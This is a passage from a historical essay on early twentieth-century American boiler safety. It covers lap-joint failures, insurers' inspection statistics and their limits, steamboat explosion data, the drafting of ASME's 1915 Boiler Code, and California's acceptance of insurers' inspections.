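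The other remedy was to stop building boilers with lap joints. Austin (2012), in *The Lynn Boiler Explosion Dec. 6, 1906*, an online discussion among steam-engine enthusiasts, points to a recommendation after the Lynn explosion that all boilers over 40 inches in diameter should have butt joints. Jim Templin, replying to Austin, argues that bad workmanship caused the failures blamed on lap joints. Boilermakers often punched rivet holes instead of drilling them, and punching hardens the surrounding steel and can start cracks. He adds that he and other enthusiasts have searched for lap cracks in smaller boilers with internal fireboxes and found none, and that Britain still allows lap joints. However, boilers that have lasted a century are a favourable sample, because the ones that cracked badly are gone.

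Templin also suggests why inspectors preferred to change the joint. Anyone can see whether a finished seam has a butt strap, but nobody can tell whether the boilermaker drilled the damaged metal out of a punched hole, because the rivet fills it.

### Restricting the joint

The Code dealt with both the workmanship and the design. It required boilermakers to drill rivet holes to full size, or to punch them small and then drill or ream them out with the plates bolted together. They also had to shape the ends of the plates at a lengthwise seam by rolling or pressure, not by blows, which ruled out the practice of shaping them with sledgehammers.

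For a shell more than 36 inches in diameter, the Code allowed only a butt joint with two straps along the length. The plates in this joint pull nearly in line, so it bends much less than a lap joint. Smaller shells could still have a lap joint at up to 100 psi, because both the average stress and the bending stress are lower in a smaller shell. Boilers up to 60 inches in diameter could also have lap joints if they were used only for low-pressure steam heating, because they ran at 15 psi or less.

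With this rule, ASME removed the conditions that produced the crack in large new boilers instead of trying to find it. Boilermakers had to buy the extra straps and rivets, and owners also bore some of the cost, including those whose lap joints would have lasted for decades.

The Code let the thousands of lap-jointed boilers already in use continue operating. California required a higher factor of safety as they aged. For a boiler with its shell exposed to the fire, the factor was 5 between fifteen and twenty years old and rose by 0.5 every five years after that. A boiler like the one at Brockton, with a calculated bursting pressure of 400 psi, would have had a limit of 80 psi at eighteen years old and about 67 psi at twenty-eight. The lower pressure reduces the stress and slows the crack, but age is a poor guide to a crack's depth, as the four-year-old boiler at Rochester had shown. The factor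 could also stay at 5 if conditions warranted it, so an inspector had to judge the condition of a seam he could not see into.

If anyone found a crack along a lengthwise riveted joint, the Code allowed no pressure on the boiler. Setting a reduced pressure would have required estimating the boiler's remaining strength, and the visible part of a lap crack gives little idea of how far it runs underneath. The rule would not have kept the Brockton boiler out of use, because its inspector had found no crack.

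## Inspection records and explosion counts

Hartford Steam Boiler's inspectors reported on every boiler they examined, and the company totaled their findings each month. It also kept a list of boiler explosions across the country. Together, these records might show which faults were common, which ones led to explosions, and whether inspection made boilers safer.

### What an inspector's report contained

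On 11 October 1907, inspector T. P. Ware examined two boilers belonging to the city of Fort Worth, Texas. Hartford Steam Boiler (1907) reported to the city that the plates and tubes were free from scale and that Ware had seen no corrosion or pitting. The braces were sound and taut, the seams showed "no sign of distress", and the appliances were in working order.

The findings contained no measurements, such as the pressure gauge's error, the pressure at which the safety valve opened or the thickness of the plates. A second inspector could only accept Ware's opinion or examine the boilers himself. The visit would have added two to the company's total of boilers inspected and nothing to its total of defects.

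### A month and a year of inspections

In November 1889, according to Hartford Steam Boiler's *The Locomotive*, the company's inspectors made 4,914 trips and visited 9,204 boilers. They examined 3,552 inside and out, and tested 640 with water pressure. They reported 8,746 defects, considered 681 of these dangerous and judged 36 boilers unsafe for further use. On most of the other visits, the inspector probably checked only the gauges, safety valves and attachments from outside, which the company's president, quoted in *American Machinist*, called "visits of inspection".

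The magazine sorted defects into 22 kinds, plus a line for anything else. Two covered dirt, one for loose sediment and one for scale baked onto the metal. Others covered damage to the metal, such as corrosion, grooves, and burned, blistered or fractured plates. There were also lines for loose braces, bad riveting, leaking seams, faults in the brickwork around the boiler, faulty water gauges, faulty or missing pressure gauges, and faulty blow-offs, the pipes for draining off dirty water. The magazine listed overloaded safety valves separately from badly made ones. "Deficiency of water" was unusual because it recorded how the attendant was running the boiler when the inspector arrived.

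The magazine also compared the whole of 1889 with the year before.

| | 1888 | 1889 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrostatic tests | 6,536 | 7,187 | +10% |
| Defects reported | 91,567 | 105,187 | +15% |
| Defects considered dangerous | 8,967 | 8,420 | −6% |
| Boilers condemned | 426 | 478 | +12% |

The company was growing, which probably explains much of the rise in tests and defects. Its inspectors considered fewer defects dangerous but condemned more boilers, so the table does not show whether its boilers were getting safer.

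### Which faults were common

HackerNoon's *The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company*, a reprint of a March 1871 Scientific American article, gives the company's figures for that January. For several faults, the company counted the dangerous cases separately.

| Fault | Cases | Dangerous | Share dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure gauge out of order | 54 | 6 | 11% |
| Safety valve overloaded | 40 | 12 | 30% |
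| Internal grooving | 28 | 11 | 39% |
| External corrosion | 26 | 10 | 38% |
| Internal corrosion | 17 | 5 | 29% |
| Blow-out apparatus out of order | 15 | 7 | 47% |

Faulty gauges were the most common of these and the least often dangerous. Their errors ranged from −15 to +8 pounds, presumably meaning 15 psi low to 8 psi high. A gauge reading 15 psi low would reduce the example boiler's factor of safety from 5 to about 4.4, so the inspectors had reason not to call every inaccurate gauge dangerous. These errors are the best evidence in the report because a second inspector with a good test gauge could have checked them.

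The figures suggest that even a short visit to check the gauge and valve was worthwhile. They do not show how often gauges drifted, because 54 bad gauges could have come from 100 checks or from 1,000. Drift also depends on how long ago somebody last corrected the gauge. Inspectors also found that frost, rather than drift, had ruined several of these gauges.

Counting common faults also helped the company advise owners. In 1871 it recommended blowing down two or three inches of water every day if the feed water was impure, and examining the inside of the boiler every two weeks or every month. But sediment remained common. A table that Fitch reprinted from The Locomotive lists 26,808 cases of sediment or loose scale in 1915.

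### Why the defect rate could rise as boilers improved

In February 1869 the company's inspectors found 68 defects for every 100 boilers they examined. In November 1889 they found 95 for every 100 they visited. Over the same period, the number of boilers they condemned fell from about 1.2 per 100 to 0.4.

Inspectors may have found more defects in the later month only because they examined the inside of more boilers (39 per cent, compared with 25 per cent in the earlier month), and they find more when they go inside. The lower rate of condemnation may reflect better boilers, but it may also have fallen because the company had spent more than twenty years repairing or rejecting the worst ones. The 1869 rate comes from only four condemned boilers, so it could easily have been half or twice as high by chance.

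The tables also gave no threshold for calling a defect "dangerous", such as the depth of a groove. *Steam* reports that the company's inspectors had found 522,873 defects by the start of 1888 and considered 93,022 of them, or 18 per cent, dangerous. The share was 10 per cent in 1888 and 8 per cent in 1889. Without a threshold, a reader can't tell whether the share fell because defects became less serious, because inspectors recorded more trivial ones, or because they changed their idea of danger.

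*Steam* also used the totals to infer the condition of boilers in general. It gave the number of boilers inspected as 799,582, but this figure counts inspections, since the company returned to the same boilers year after year. The insured boilers were also unrepresentative. The company required repairs before it would insure a boiler, which made its boilers better than average, but owners worried about their boilers had more reason to want insurance. The first effect was probably larger, but the company's records can't show by how much.

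Selection also makes it hard to measure how many explosions inspection prevented. Suppose insured boilers explode a third as often as uninsured ones. If their owners are careful enough that these boilers would have exploded at half the uninsured rate even without inspection, then inspection lowered the rate from a half to a third of the uninsured rate. It would have prevented a third of the explosions that insured boilers would otherwise have had, but a simple comparison with uninsured boilers would give two-thirds.

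### Counting explosions

The company's list of explosions included uninsured boilers, locomotives and steamboats. *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* (Scientific American, 1881) gives the company's figures for 1880, and *Steam* gives the number of explosions in 1887. The other figures below come from The Locomotive.

| Year | Explosions | Killed | Injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1880 | 170 | 259 | 555 |
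| 1886 | not given | 254 | 314 |
| 1887 | 198 | 264 | 388 |
| 1888 | markedly more than in 1889 | 331 | 505 |
| 1889 | 180 | 304 | 433 |

Subtracting the 304 deaths from the magazine's total of 737 casualties gives 433 injuries for 1889. By 1897 the company's annual count had risen to 365 explosions, an average of one a day.

The company relied largely on newspapers, so it missed some explosions and heard of others late. In December 1889 a boiler exploded at a coal mine near Alliance, Ohio, killing the engineer. The magazine noted that the mine's other boiler had exploded a week earlier, leaving this one to do the work of two, but the December list has no separate entry for the earlier explosion. Better newspaper coverage could therefore raise the count even if the number of explosions stayed the same.

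The result also depends on what counts as one explosion. In its summaries for 1888 and 1889, the company counted each boiler separately when several burst together. When five boilers exploded at a planing mill in Chattanooga in October 1889, killing one man, the company counted five explosions.

Some of the variation from year to year is chance. If boilers explode independently at a steady rate, a yearly count of about 180 will typically vary by its square root, or about 13, so chance would often produce a difference as large as that between 198 and 180. The count varies more when boilers burst in groups. Deaths vary even more because a single explosion can kill many people. In 1889, an explosion under a Hartford hotel and another on the Mississippi steamer Corona together killed 59 people, nearly a fifth of that year's deaths from boiler explosions.

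The counts can't be turned into a reliable rate because there was no national register of boilers, so the number in use was uncertain. In 1880, 47 of the 170 explosions were in sawmills and other woodworking mills. Sawmill boilers may have been unusually dangerous, or there may have been a great many of them. Dividing the explosions by the number of boilers that Hartford Steam Boiler inspected would not help, because most of the boilers that exploded may have belonged to owners who were not its customers.

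### What else could reduce explosions after 1915

These counts all date from 1915 or earlier, so they cannot show whether explosions fell after the Code appeared. They show that the national total roughly doubled between 1880 and 1897, while private inspection was expanding. The number of boilers was also growing, so the increase does not mean that inspection failed.

Hartford Steam Boiler continued to publish explosion reports in its magazine, and *Explosion Reports from the Early-1930s* collects some of the later ones. But even a steep fall in the yearly total would not show what caused it, because boilers and their uses were changing for other reasons. According to Brennan, before 1900 steel replaced wrought iron in boiler drums, makers introduced butted plates, and new water-tube designs appeared. A water-tube boiler divides much of its water among narrow tubes, so one burst tube usually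 releases less energy than a torn shell. Central power stations had also opened, and a turbine-driven electric plant entered service in 1903. A factory that bought electricity could scrap its boiler, which would reduce explosions without making any remaining boiler safer.

The possible causes would have affected different boilers.

| Possible cause | Where explosions should fall |
|---|---|
| The Code's construction rules | Among new boilers, and in the total as they replace old ones |
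| Compulsory state inspection | Among old and new boilers in states with a law |
| Better steel and designs | Among new boilers, even in states without a law |
| Electricity from central stations | In the total, but not in the rate per boiler |

The best test of the Code's effect would compare boilers of the same age and type in states that had adopted the Code and states that had not. It would still understate the effect if manufacturers sold Code boilers everywhere to avoid making two kinds.

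The construction rules could reduce explosions only slowly, because owners kept their old boilers. If owners replaced 4 per cent a year, Code boilers would make up about 40 per cent of the total after ten years. If the new boilers exploded half as often as the old ones, the overall explosion rate would have fallen by 20 per cent. Brennan reports that 20,000 boilers carried the National Board's designation by 1924. These were probably a minority of American boilers, since Britain alone had at least 100,000 boilers in the 1860s. A sudden fall in explosions soon after 1915 would therefore point to a faster cause, such as compulsory inspection or a slump in industry.

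### The evidence from steamboats

Economic historians have better data for steamboats on the western rivers, because they can estimate how much people travelled. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) uses figures from Denault's 1993 doctoral thesis to study explosions between 1825 and 1860. It examines whether federal laws of 1838 and 1852 made boilers safer, or whether boilers were improving anyway.

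The paper's rates and mileage give the number of explosions in each period. The table below compares that number with the distance people travelled and the size of the fleet. It omits 1830 because the paper's mileage for that year repeats the 1828 figures and looks like a misprint.

| Years | Explosions | Per 100 million person-miles | Per 100,000 tons of boats a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 17 | 3.8 | 19 |
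| 1831–38 | 63 | 2.1 | 16 |
| 1839–45 | 61 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 1846–52 | 90 | 0.8 | 9.5 |
| 1853–60 | 47 | 0.2 | 3.0 |

Langlois and colleagues concluded that travel was already getting safer before the 1852 law, and that the law made it safer still. After controlling for a steady trend, the age of the fleet and the number of people on each boat, they found that the explosion rate was about 65 per cent lower after 1852. The 1838 law had no statistically significant effect. They also projected the earlier trend forward. The actual rate was 77 per cent below this projection in 1853 but only 42 per cent below it in 1860, so the 1852 law's apparent benefit shrank with time.

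They had several explanations for the long improvement. Many explosions happened at or near docks because a boat's engine drove its feed pumps. When the boat stopped, the engine and pumps stopped too, but the fires kept boiling the water away. A separately driven "doctor pump", which spread in the years before 1852, could keep filling the boilers. Glass water gauges and wrought-iron boiler heads were also becoming more common. Ownership became more concentrated, which may have given owners more reason to supervise their crews.

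The last column of the table makes the laws look more important than the paper does. Person-miles per ton of shipping roughly tripled between 1825 and 1860, so explosions per person-mile would have fallen even if every boiler had stayed equally dangerous. Explosions per ton fell by more than a third after 1838, hardly changed until 1852, and then fell by two-thirds. These simple averages don't account for the age of the boats, but they suggest that the paper's failure to detect an effect from the 1838 law is weak evidence that there was none.

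The 1838 law required two inspections a year but gave the inspectors no criteria. Their only income was the $5 fee that the boat's owner paid for each inspection. The 1852 law limited working pressure to 110 psi and required a yearly hydrostatic test at one and a half times the working pressure. It also required a locked safety valve, stamped boiler iron and an adequate supply of feed water, and let inspectors license engineers. Langlois and colleagues thought the hydrostatic tests were especially important, but all these rules took effect together, so their separate effects can't be determined from the figures. Licensed engineers who kept the boilers full might have prevented as many explosions as the hydrostatic tests did.

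Steamboats therefore provide fairly good evidence that compulsory inspection could help when the law specified what to test and did not make the inspector depend on the owner for his fee. They are weaker evidence about factory boilers sixty years later, which were made of better metal and which insurers often already inspected.

### Learning from losses

An insurer could learn more than a newspaper reader because it knew both what its inspectors had found and which boilers later exploded. But explosions were so rare that learning from them took years. Suppose an insurer insures 50,000 boilers and one in 2,000 explodes each year. If 500 of the boilers have a defect that doesn't affect the risk, the insurer should expect about one explosion among those 500 every four years. If the defect triples the risk, it should expect about three. The difference would start to look convincing after roughly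 ten years, when the expected totals would be about 2.5 and 7.5.

Repairs made it harder to compare inspection records with explosion counts. When an inspector found a dangerous groove, the owner usually had to fix it or lose his insurance, so the insurer never learned whether the boiler would have exploded. A defect could look harmless in the loss record because inspectors were good at finding it. The insurer could have measured the danger directly only by leaving some of these boilers unrepaired.

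An insurer's loss ratio, the share of premiums it pays out in claims, was a quicker guide than explosion counts alone, but harder to interpret. Fitch wrote that experience had shown that inspection made this ratio decline, but it also falls if the insurer raises its prices or turns away bad boilers.

Instrument errors were easier to learn about because the insurer did not have to wait for an accident. An inspector could compare a gauge with his test gauge on every visit. After a few thousand visits, the insurer would know how far gauges drifted in a year and could decide how often to check them.

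The most informative losses were explosions of boilers that had passed inspection, like those at Rochester and Brockton. Hartford Steam Boiler learned from them that its inspectors had no reading that would reveal lap-joint cracks. Reports like the one from Fort Worth could not have shown this, however many there were, because a boiler with a hidden crack would have received the same report as a sound one.

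## How manufacturers, insurers and engineers agreed on one text

Hartford Steam Boiler could refuse to insure a boiler with a lap joint, but it could not stop anyone from building one. If the only way to prevent hidden cracks was to use a different seam, the insurer needed the boilermakers to change how they built boilers. The boilermakers wanted to know that their competitors would bear the same expense. Insurers, builders and engineers took from 1888 to 1915 to agree on a common set of rules.

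### From measuring boilers to building them

ASME's first agreed text on boilers was its Code for the Conduct of Trials of Steam Boilers (1884), which ASME counts as its first standard. It dealt with measuring a boiler's performance, not with explosions. Buyers wanted to know how much steam they would get from a ton of coal, and a builder could improve that figure by choosing the conditions of the trial. For example, warm feed water needs less heat to boil, so the same boiler appears to perform better.

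Engineers removed this advantage by converting every result to one set of conditions, in which the water starts at 212°F and turns to steam at that temperature. Making a pound of steam at 100 psi from feed water at 100°F takes about 1,120 Btu, compared with 970 under the standard conditions. If a boiler evaporated 9 pounds of water per pound of coal in such a trial, its converted result would be 9 × 1,120 ÷ 970, or about 10.4 pounds. Manufacturers could accept this conversion without changing how they built boilers.

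The Hartford Standards of 1888 required more, because they covered the boilers themselves. Brennan reports that the American Boiler Manufacturers Association adopted them in 1889 as the Uniform Steam Boiler Specifications. A builder who followed the insurer's own standards could expect less trouble when his customer applied for a policy. But no law required builders to follow the standards, and those outside the association could ignore them.

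The standards the association adopted in 1889 probably also allowed lap seams, the most dangerous kind, since Hartford Steam Boiler accepted the lap-seamed Brockton boiler two years later.

### Massachusetts writes its own rules

After the explosions at Brockton and Lynn, the governor of Massachusetts demanded prompt action in his inaugural address. Legislators had several proposals before them in 1907. The Massachusetts House of Representatives' *An Act To Require Boiler Insurance Companies To Make A Detailed Return* (1907) would have sent the insurers' inspection findings to the chief of the District Police, the state force that inspected boilers. The House's *Resolve To Provide For Steam Boiler Investigations* (1907) covered both investigations and apparatus for the force's boiler inspection department. Judging by their titles, both measures would have given the state more information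 about boilers without changing how new ones were built.

Massachusetts' lasting response was a Board of Boiler Rules, which could set requirements for construction. ASME's own accounts differ on who created it. *The True Harnessing of Steam* says ASME assembled the five members and the legislature then endorsed their rules, while *140 Years and Counting* credits the state with creating the board.

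The statute settles this in favour of Massachusetts. Under the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 10*, part of the current boiler law, the state fire marshal appoints the Board, and a state inspection official chairs it. According to Justia's *2019 Massachusetts General Laws*, the Board's rules have the force of law once it has filed them. A private society could not have given itself these powers. The original act was worded differently, but the Board was already using public authority in its first years. The Massachusetts Senate's 1909 bill, *An Act Relative To The Data Report*, concerned a report that the Board required.

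ASME's history of its standards also dates the state's boiler act to 1909, which is too late. The legislature created the Board in 1907, and the state archive holds another law from 1908, the Massachusetts General Court's *An Act Relative To The Operation And Inspection Of Steam Boilers*. The Board published brief rules that year, including pressure limits, such as 25 psi for cast-iron boilers, and requirements for plugs and rivets.

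Under the present law, the Board has a chairman and one seat each for boiler users, manufacturers, insurers and the operating engineers who run the boilers. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 2* also lets the Board adopt the rules of "a recognized engineering organization" instead of writing its own. A state can therefore use a private society's text while keeping the decision to adopt it.

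### What a second rulebook cost a builder

Ohio passed its own boiler law in 1911. A builder who sold in several states now had to check each design against more than one set of rules, and even a small difference between them could be expensive.

Suppose a customer wants to run the example boiler, with its 60-inch shell of ⅜-inch plate, at 110 psi. A state that requires a factor of safety of 5 would allow about 112 psi, but a neighbouring state that requires a factor of 6 would allow only 94 psi. To reach 110 psi there, the builder would have to use ½-inch plate, which takes a third more steel, because 7/16-inch plate would raise the limit only to about 109 psi. A difference this large was realistic, since draft orders for the California Industrial Accident Commission in 1916 proposed a factor of at least 6 for newly installed boilers that lacked ASME's stamp.

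A builder who made every boiler to the strictest state's rules would lose orders in more lenient states to anyone who used thinner plate. If he built separately for each state, he could not keep finished boilers in stock without guessing where they would sell, and when a customer cancelled, he might not be able to sell the boiler in another state. Owners faced the same problem when selling used boilers.

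Charles Gorton, who chaired the American Uniform Boiler Law Society, said he had seen a boiler with twenty-two stamps on it. Each stamp represented a set of requirements that somebody had to check. Gorton was campaigning for uniform laws, so he had good reason to pick an extreme case.

A uniform rule also protected careful builders from being undercut. A builder who used butt straps and drilled rivet holes had higher costs than a competitor who didn't, unless the law required both to use them. Some manufacturers therefore had a commercial reason to want strict rules, provided the rules were the same everywhere.

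### The people who wrote the Code

Edward Meier was well placed to bring these interests together because in 1911 he was president of both ASME and the Heine Boiler Company, and was active in the manufacturers' association. ASME credits him with proposing the Code that year. On 15 September the society appointed a committee under John Stevens, a consulting engineer and former member of the Massachusetts Board. Later accounts confuse the two bodies, possibly because Stevens worked for both.

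The committee's final report, submitted in February 1915, lists eight members, two of whom, Meier and H. C. Meinholtz, had died by then. It also names seventeen engineers who formed an advisory committee. The table groups all twenty-five by the interest or occupation that the report and Brennan give for them.

| Interest | Main committee | Advisory committee |
|---|---|---|
| Boiler manufacturers and particular types of boiler | 3 | 8 |
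| Steelmakers | 1 | 0 |
| Insurers | 1 | 1 |
| Boiler users | 0 | 2 |
| ASME's railroad sub-committee | 0 | 4 |
| Consulting engineers | 1 | 1 |
| Engineering teachers | 2 | 1 |
| **Total** | **8** | **17** |

William Boehm of the Fidelity and Casualty Company of New York represented insurers on the main committee, and S. F. Jeter of Hartford Steam Boiler represented them on the advisory committee. Their companies competed, but both would have to pay if a boiler they insured exploded, and both had years of inspection reports to draw on. With only two of the twenty-five seats, Boehm and Jeter could not outvote the other members, so their influence came from their employers' ability to refuse to insure a boiler.

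The steelmaker was Charles Huston. Richard Hammond, Meinholtz and Meier represented the boilermakers, and the two professors were Rolla Carpenter and Edward Miller, who had examined the Morewood Lake boiler. The advisers included Gorton, for steel heating boilers, and a delegate from the makers of threshing machines, whose portable boilers might operate in more than one state. The users' representatives, I. E. Moultrop and H. G. Stott, were both engineers at large electric power plants, so the small laundries and sawmills that also bought boilers had no representative.

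Neither list included anyone representing a state government, although the committee was writing rules for states to adopt, or anyone representing the men who fired boilers and worked beside them. State boards could make up for this when they adopted the text. For example, the Maine House of Representatives' *An Act to Create a Board of Boiler Rules* (1925) proposed a five-member board that included an operating engineer, and rules that followed ASME's Code.

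### The negotiations of 1914

In September and October 1914 the committee conferred with steelmakers and boilermakers, who approved a modified specification for boiler plate. The committee needed the steelmakers' consent because a builder could not use the specified plate if the mills declined to roll it, or if they charged so much that his customers bought something else.

The published specification does not show who asked for which clause, but it is fairly clear whose interests several of them served. The mills obtained an allowance for slightly thin plate, permission to replace a flawed test strip, and a limit of five working days for buyers to reject steel based on their own chemical analysis. Buyers obtained free entry to the mill while it worked on their order, and the right to reject a plate that later proved defective. The boilermaker would lose the most if a defect was discovered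 late, because by then he had paid for cutting, rolling and riveting the plate as well as for the steel. Testing at the mill before shipment protected him from much of that loss.

The rule on flawed strips was weaker than an inspector might have wanted, but the mills accepted tests on every plate. They might have insisted on only a few tests from each melt, which the Code allowed for rivet steel.

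Other objections went beyond particular clauses. *The True Harnessing of Steam* reports that some engineers and company officials thought the Code too complicated or too much like regulation, and that some boilermakers opposed limits on steam pressure. Such limits would have affected some makers more than others. The finished Code's pressure limit for boilers with cast-iron headers, for example, hurt a firm that specialised in them and helped rivals that used steel.

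John C. Parker, a Philadelphia engineer involved in making boilers, objected most fiercely. In a 1914 letter to ASME, he protested its support for "the propaganda for state control of boiler design". He also accused the society of underhanded dealings and of trying to sabotage his company and others. ASME's account gives no evidence for or against the sabotage accusation. Parker was right that the Code would lead to state control of design, since its supporters wanted states to enforce it.

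Several railroad managers wanted separate inspection requirements for their boilers. The committee's original task covered steam boilers and other pressure vessels, including their care in service, but its report covered only stationary boilers, and the members described it as just a portion of the work. ASME did not publish rules for locomotive boilers until 1921, or for pressure vessels without a fire until 1925, according to its *Standards and Certification Chronology*. By putting these off, the committee could publish its first rules without having to satisfy every industry.

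ASME printed the *Report of the committee to formulate standard specifications* (1914) as a 114-page preprint of its *Transactions*. The edition submitted in February 1915 also has 114 pages before its index, so the two texts are probably very similar. The committee wrote that its advisers had approved the rules unanimously.

### Terms that opponents could accept

In its cover letter, the committee told ASME's governing council that the primary object of the rules was "to secure safe boilers". It added that it had considered the interests of users and manufacturers, and had set requirements that would not cause "undue hardship by departing too widely from present practice".

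This reassured builders that they would not have to replace their machinery and designs all at once. The committee could require what the better shops already did and make the others catch up. For example, builders already knew how to make the butt joint, so the new rule required extra straps and rivets but no invention.

If every builder uses a dangerous joint, a committee that stays close to present practice will leave it in place, as the Hartford Standards probably did in 1888. By 1914 Massachusetts had been regulating boilers for several years, with Stevens's help, and that experience made it harder for builders to argue that state rules would ruin them.

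Owners worried instead that the committee would apply its rules for new boilers to all those already in service. Many of these had lap joints, and their owners would have had to scrap boilers that might have lasted for decades. ASME estimates that about 100,000 boilers were in service in the United States by 1890. Even if the rules had affected only one in ten, 10,000 owners would have had a reason to fight the Code in their state legislatures.

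The committee therefore divided the text into Part I, with 81 pages on new installations, and Part II, with five pages on existing ones. An owner could keep an old boiler under the easier rules of Part II, so the cost of the new construction rules fell mainly on people who were buying a boiler anyway. This compromise meant that the public had to live near the old boilers until they wore out.

The committee's last recommendation was the important one for a builder who expected to invent something the rules did not foresee, because neither concession would have satisfied him. The committee asked ASME to appoint a permanent committee that would revise the rules "as the state of the art advances" and meet at least once every two years to hear all interested parties. A builder who lost an argument in 1914 could return with test results, and so could an inspector who had found a new kind of failure.

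Two years was a long time to wait with an order to fill. Under draft rules in the Massachusetts Board of Boiler Rules' *522 CMR* (2017), the Board would hear petitions for changes more often, every May and November. ASME dealt with part of the delay in June 1915 by setting up a procedure for answering questions about the Code between revisions. An answer could be an interpretation, which explained an existing rule, or a case, which could cover a situation the rules had not provided for.

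Without such a procedure, states that adopted the same text could still have ended up with different rules. If one state's inspector accepted an unusual fitting and another's rejected it, the builder would again face conflicting requirements. With a single published answer, both inspectors could apply the same rule. Cases also let the committee address new technology before it was ready to write permanent rules. ASME first covered nuclear power through cases in 1956 and published a separate section on nuclear vessels in 1963.

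State officials gained a formal role in revising the Code in October 1916, when ASME formed a conference committee. Its members came only from states and cities that had adopted the Code or were about to. These officials could now object to revisions before they had to enforce them.

### Did the trade write its own rules?

To a large extent it did. Boilermakers and steelmakers held half the seats on the main committee and nearly half of all twenty-five seats. The history of the work also came partly from insiders: ASME published *History of the ASME boiler code* (1955) by Arthur Greene, who had sat on the advisory committee as an engineering teacher.

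One reason to let people in the trade write the code was that they had knowledge state officials lacked. An official could decide that boilers should be safer, but he needed a boilermaker to tell him whether a shop could drill a hole in a particular place, and a steelmaker to tell him how much plate from the same melt varied. Another reason was that the trade's interests conflicted. Boilermakers wanted better steel than mills might choose to supply, users wanted cheap boilers that did not explode, and insurers paid for some of the failures. An agreement among these groups is better evidence than a builder's private assurance, because some of them would lose money if it was wrong.

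But no committee member's employer paid for every death among workers and neighbours. Requiring unanimity can also weaken rules, because any member can demand a concession by threatening to withhold approval. The Code's rule on safety valves is consistent with this, since it let each maker vouch for the discharge he stamped on his own valves.

California is a partial check on whether the rules for new boilers were too lenient. In 1916 its Industrial Accident Commission asked two sub-committees to draft boiler orders. They included delegates from the unions of boilermakers, operating engineers and firemen, officials from San Francisco and Los Angeles, and, on each sub-committee, someone from Hartford Steam Boiler. Their draft changed ten paragraphs of the Code, all about existing boilers. It left the text for new boilers unchanged, though it added some requirements of its own. The delegates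 may have thought the rules for new boilers strict enough, or accepted some weak ones to keep California's text the same as everyone else's.

Parker complained of almost the opposite, that established firms could use strict rules to shut out a competitor. The Code's costs to builders don't refute this, because a large company that already made butt joints and drilled its rivet holes would hardly notice a rule requiring them, while a small shop might have to buy new machines. The small shop could object at hearings, but its rivals could still be among the people who decided.

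Something close to what Parker feared happened about sixty years later. A small company, Hydrolevel, sold a device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low, after a short delay. An executive of its main competitor, McDonnell & Miller, was vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee on heating boilers, and the chairman was an executive of Hartford Steam Boiler. The two men helped draft a question to ASME about such delays, and the chairman then prepared the society's answer. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used the answer to tell customers that Hydrolevel's device did not meet the Code. In 1982 the United States Supreme Court held ASME liable under antitrust law for what its volunteers did in its name.

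## How states and insurers came to rely on each other's inspections

When ASME published the Code in 1915, nobody had to obey it. ASME could write rules and design a stamp, but it had no power to shut down a boiler or fine a builder. The National Board's *Recommended Boiler and Pressure Vessel Safety Legislation*, a model for states without a boiler law, warns that guidelines do little to protect the public unless the law requires them.

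To enforce the Code, a state needed a law and enough people who could tell whether a boiler complied. Insurers already employed many such people, so states began to accept insurers' inspections in place of their own, on conditions that California set out in unusual detail.

### Putting a private text into law

Wisconsin adopted its own boiler rules in December 1914. Less than a year later, the state amended them in many respects to bring them closer to ASME's, according to the Industrial Commission of Wisconsin's *Boiler and Unfired Pressure Vessel Code* (1957).

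California copied Wisconsin's method of making rules. The State of California (1913) created an Industrial Accident Commission, effective January 1914. Cook, a state safety engineer, explains in *A Century as a Jurisdiction* that the legislature wrote broad statutes and left the details to the commission, which could change a rule about gauges without a new act.

California's commission made the Code's 1914 edition part of its boiler orders and printed the whole text with them. Because the orders named a specific edition, later changes by ASME had no force in California until the commission accepted them. This kept the state in control of its own law, but its rules could fall behind the Code. Cook reports that California first revised its orders in 1925, when it adopted the 1924 edition. By then it had also stopped printing the Code in full, so anyone who wanted to read the main sections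 had to pay $1.30 plus postage.

Western boilermakers worried that a national code would let eastern firms take over their market. Cook says that California's leading manufacturer instead built more boilers in the three years after adoption than in the previous ten, and 30 per cent more cheaply. Wartime demand may explain much of the extra output, though it would not normally make boilers cheaper. Larger production runs of one design might have lowered the cost, but Cook does not break down the costs.

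### California's terms for insurers

The boiler that exploded at Lynn in 1906 had been exempt from state inspection because it was insured. The California Industrial Accident Commission proposed a similar exemption, with conditions, in its draft orders of 1916. It would accept an insurer's annual inspection if the insurer's rules conformed to the state's orders and its inspector held a state certificate of competency. The inspector would also have to report on the state's forms, and the commission would have to receive a copy within 21 days.

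To get the certificate, an inspector had to pass an examination on how to build, install, run, maintain and repair boilers, and on California's rules. If he failed, he could try again after ninety days. The commission could revoke a certificate for cause, but had to give the inspector a hearing if he asked for one. His certificate also ended when he left his employer, so a man who left an insurance company could not go on approving boilers independently. He could renew the certificate without another examination if he found work as an inspector within a year.

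After each annual inspection, the inspector issued a certificate stating the pressure allowed for the next year. An insurance company's employee therefore set a legal limit, but the state controlled the examination, the form and the method of calculation.

The arrangement saved the state many visits, and owners had to cool, drain and clean the boiler for one inspector instead of two. Insurers could offer a policy that included the inspection the state required. The common form made reports easier to compare, provided inspectors had to record measurements on it. If they had to state only whether the boiler was in good order, the state would receive opinions like the one Hartford Steam Boiler had sent to Fort Worth in 1907.

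The draft also required insurers to report immediately every boiler they refused to insure or stopped insuring, with the owner's name, the location and the reasons. Without this rule, an owner whose insurer had found a dangerous fault could give up the policy and keep running the boiler. The insurer would no longer inspect it, and the state could lose track of it. With the rule, the commission knew where to send its own inspector and could notice if one company rejected a boiler and another soon accepted it.

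Such reports would have been few enough to follow up. Cook cites figures from Hartford Steam Boiler's magazine for 1920, when inspectors made 393,900 internal inspections and found 1,139 boilers uninsurable, or about 3 per 1,000 inspections. At that rate, a company making 10,000 internal inspections a year in California would have reported about 29 boilers on these grounds.

The draft was less careful about owners who inspected their own boilers. A corporation could employ a certified inspector and avoid state inspection on much the same terms as an insurer's customer. It would bear much of the cost of an explosion, but it would also gain from keeping a doubtful boiler running, and it could dismiss an inspector who objected. The commission's main protection against this was its power to revoke the inspector's certificate. The draft also exempted boilers used only for agriculture from inspection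 altogether.

### What took effect in 1917

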